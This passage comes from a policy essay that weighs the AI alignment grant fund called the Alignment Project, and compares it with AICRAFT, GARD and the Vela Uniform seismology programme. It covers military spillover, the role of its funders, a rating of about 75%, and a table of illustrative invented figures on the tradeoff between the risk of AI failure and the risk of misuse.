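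Although the project is described as civilian, its results could also be used in military work. Its funders include government bodies in Canada and Australia, charities and investors, as well as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Quinn reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the first round. These four companies build or run many of the most capable AI systems, so they are the most likely clients. All four have also supplied AI to the Pentagon or agreed to do so. If one of the 60 projects finds a way to make models follow instructions more reliably, OpenAI could use it in the next ChatGPT and in its military work.

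A researcher who chose the Alignment Project over AICRAFT to keep her work away from armies would therefore be relying on publication terms and luck. Her choice would make more sense if she cared mostly about which systems benefit first. To prevent a catastrophe, a method has to reach the most capable models, and a fund that includes their developers gives it a direct route. So a is probably higher for the Alignment Project than for AICRAFT, even though no client can order anyone to adopt the results.

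The companies' involvement also contributes to h. A developer that trusts its models more will release them sooner and give them more access, just as an army would. The fund offers investment from its private backers to help turn alignment research into products, which need buyers to survive. This could draw researchers towards problems whose solutions make AI more useful, though a fund that also has government and charity backers can pay for work that no company would.

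Much of the research probably depended on the fund. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put 2024 spending on technical alignment by Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, at about $12 million. At the exchange rate Transformer used, £27 million is about $36 million, three times as much. But one of the outputs, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), also had money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, so some of that work might have gone ahead anyway. The openly published paper is about whether training a model on material about good conduct before the final stage of its training has lasting effects.

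The institute had expected to open a second round of applications in summer 2026, but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, although it plans other academic grants. Vela Uniform's researchers also had reason to complain about their budgets, but ARPA funded seismology for more than thirty years. If alignment needs similarly sustained funding, a single round of grants may train people whom a military or a company then employs.

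The Alignment Project rates about 75%, with a range from 50% to 85%. Its projects address the failures that worry alignment researchers most, its results are reaching the public, and its grants are large enough for serious work. Someone who thinks that partly successful alignment is worse than none, as Krueger fears, could still rate it below 50%, because it gives usable methods to the companies with the strongest reasons to hurry.

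The most useful evidence for revising the rating would be whether a developer has ever delayed or restricted a model because of research the project funded. If a developer did so even once with a model that turned out to be dangerous, the rating should rise above 85%. If by 2028 the developers have cited the research only when announcing releases, it should drop to about 60%.

### When reviewers agree on the facts

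People can give the same answers to all six questions and still reach opposite ratings of the three AI programmes, because they disagree about what causes catastrophes. One reviewer might attribute 80% of the risk to systems that fail or don't follow instructions and 20% to people who misuse working systems, while another might reverse those shares. Suppose both accept the invented figures below, which show how much each programme lowers the risk from failure and raises the risk from misuse, in parts per 100,000.

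| | Fall in risk from failure | Rise in risk from misuse | Net fall if failure is 80% of the risk | Net fall if failure is 20% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| AICRAFT | 0.03 | 0.02 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Alignment Project | 3 | 1 | +2.2 | −0.2 |

The reviewer who fears failure scores the Alignment Project at 2.2 (3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2), while the reviewer who fears misuse scores it at −0.2 (3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8). They disagree about all three programmes, including the one with a civilian funder, and learning more about DARPA wouldn't settle the disagreement.

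They can still support the same project without agreeing about the main danger. The reviewer who fears misuse will approve of any project that lowers the risk from failure by more than four times as much as it raises the risk from misuse. With these figures, AICRAFT would qualify if its misuse figure fell from 0.02 to below 0.0075. Better terms might achieve this, for example by letting researchers publish everything and keeping the engineers away from any system that chooses targets. The same reviewer would have reason to ask the Alignment Project for better terms too, since its misuse figure would have to fall from 1 to below 0.75.

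Vela Uniform doesn't fit the table because the disagreement about it is over the value of test-ban treaties, which no contract term could settle. Someone who thinks test bans prevented wars and someone who thinks they only made the arms race easier to tolerate could both accept everything the National Research Council reports about the programme's budgets and seismographs.
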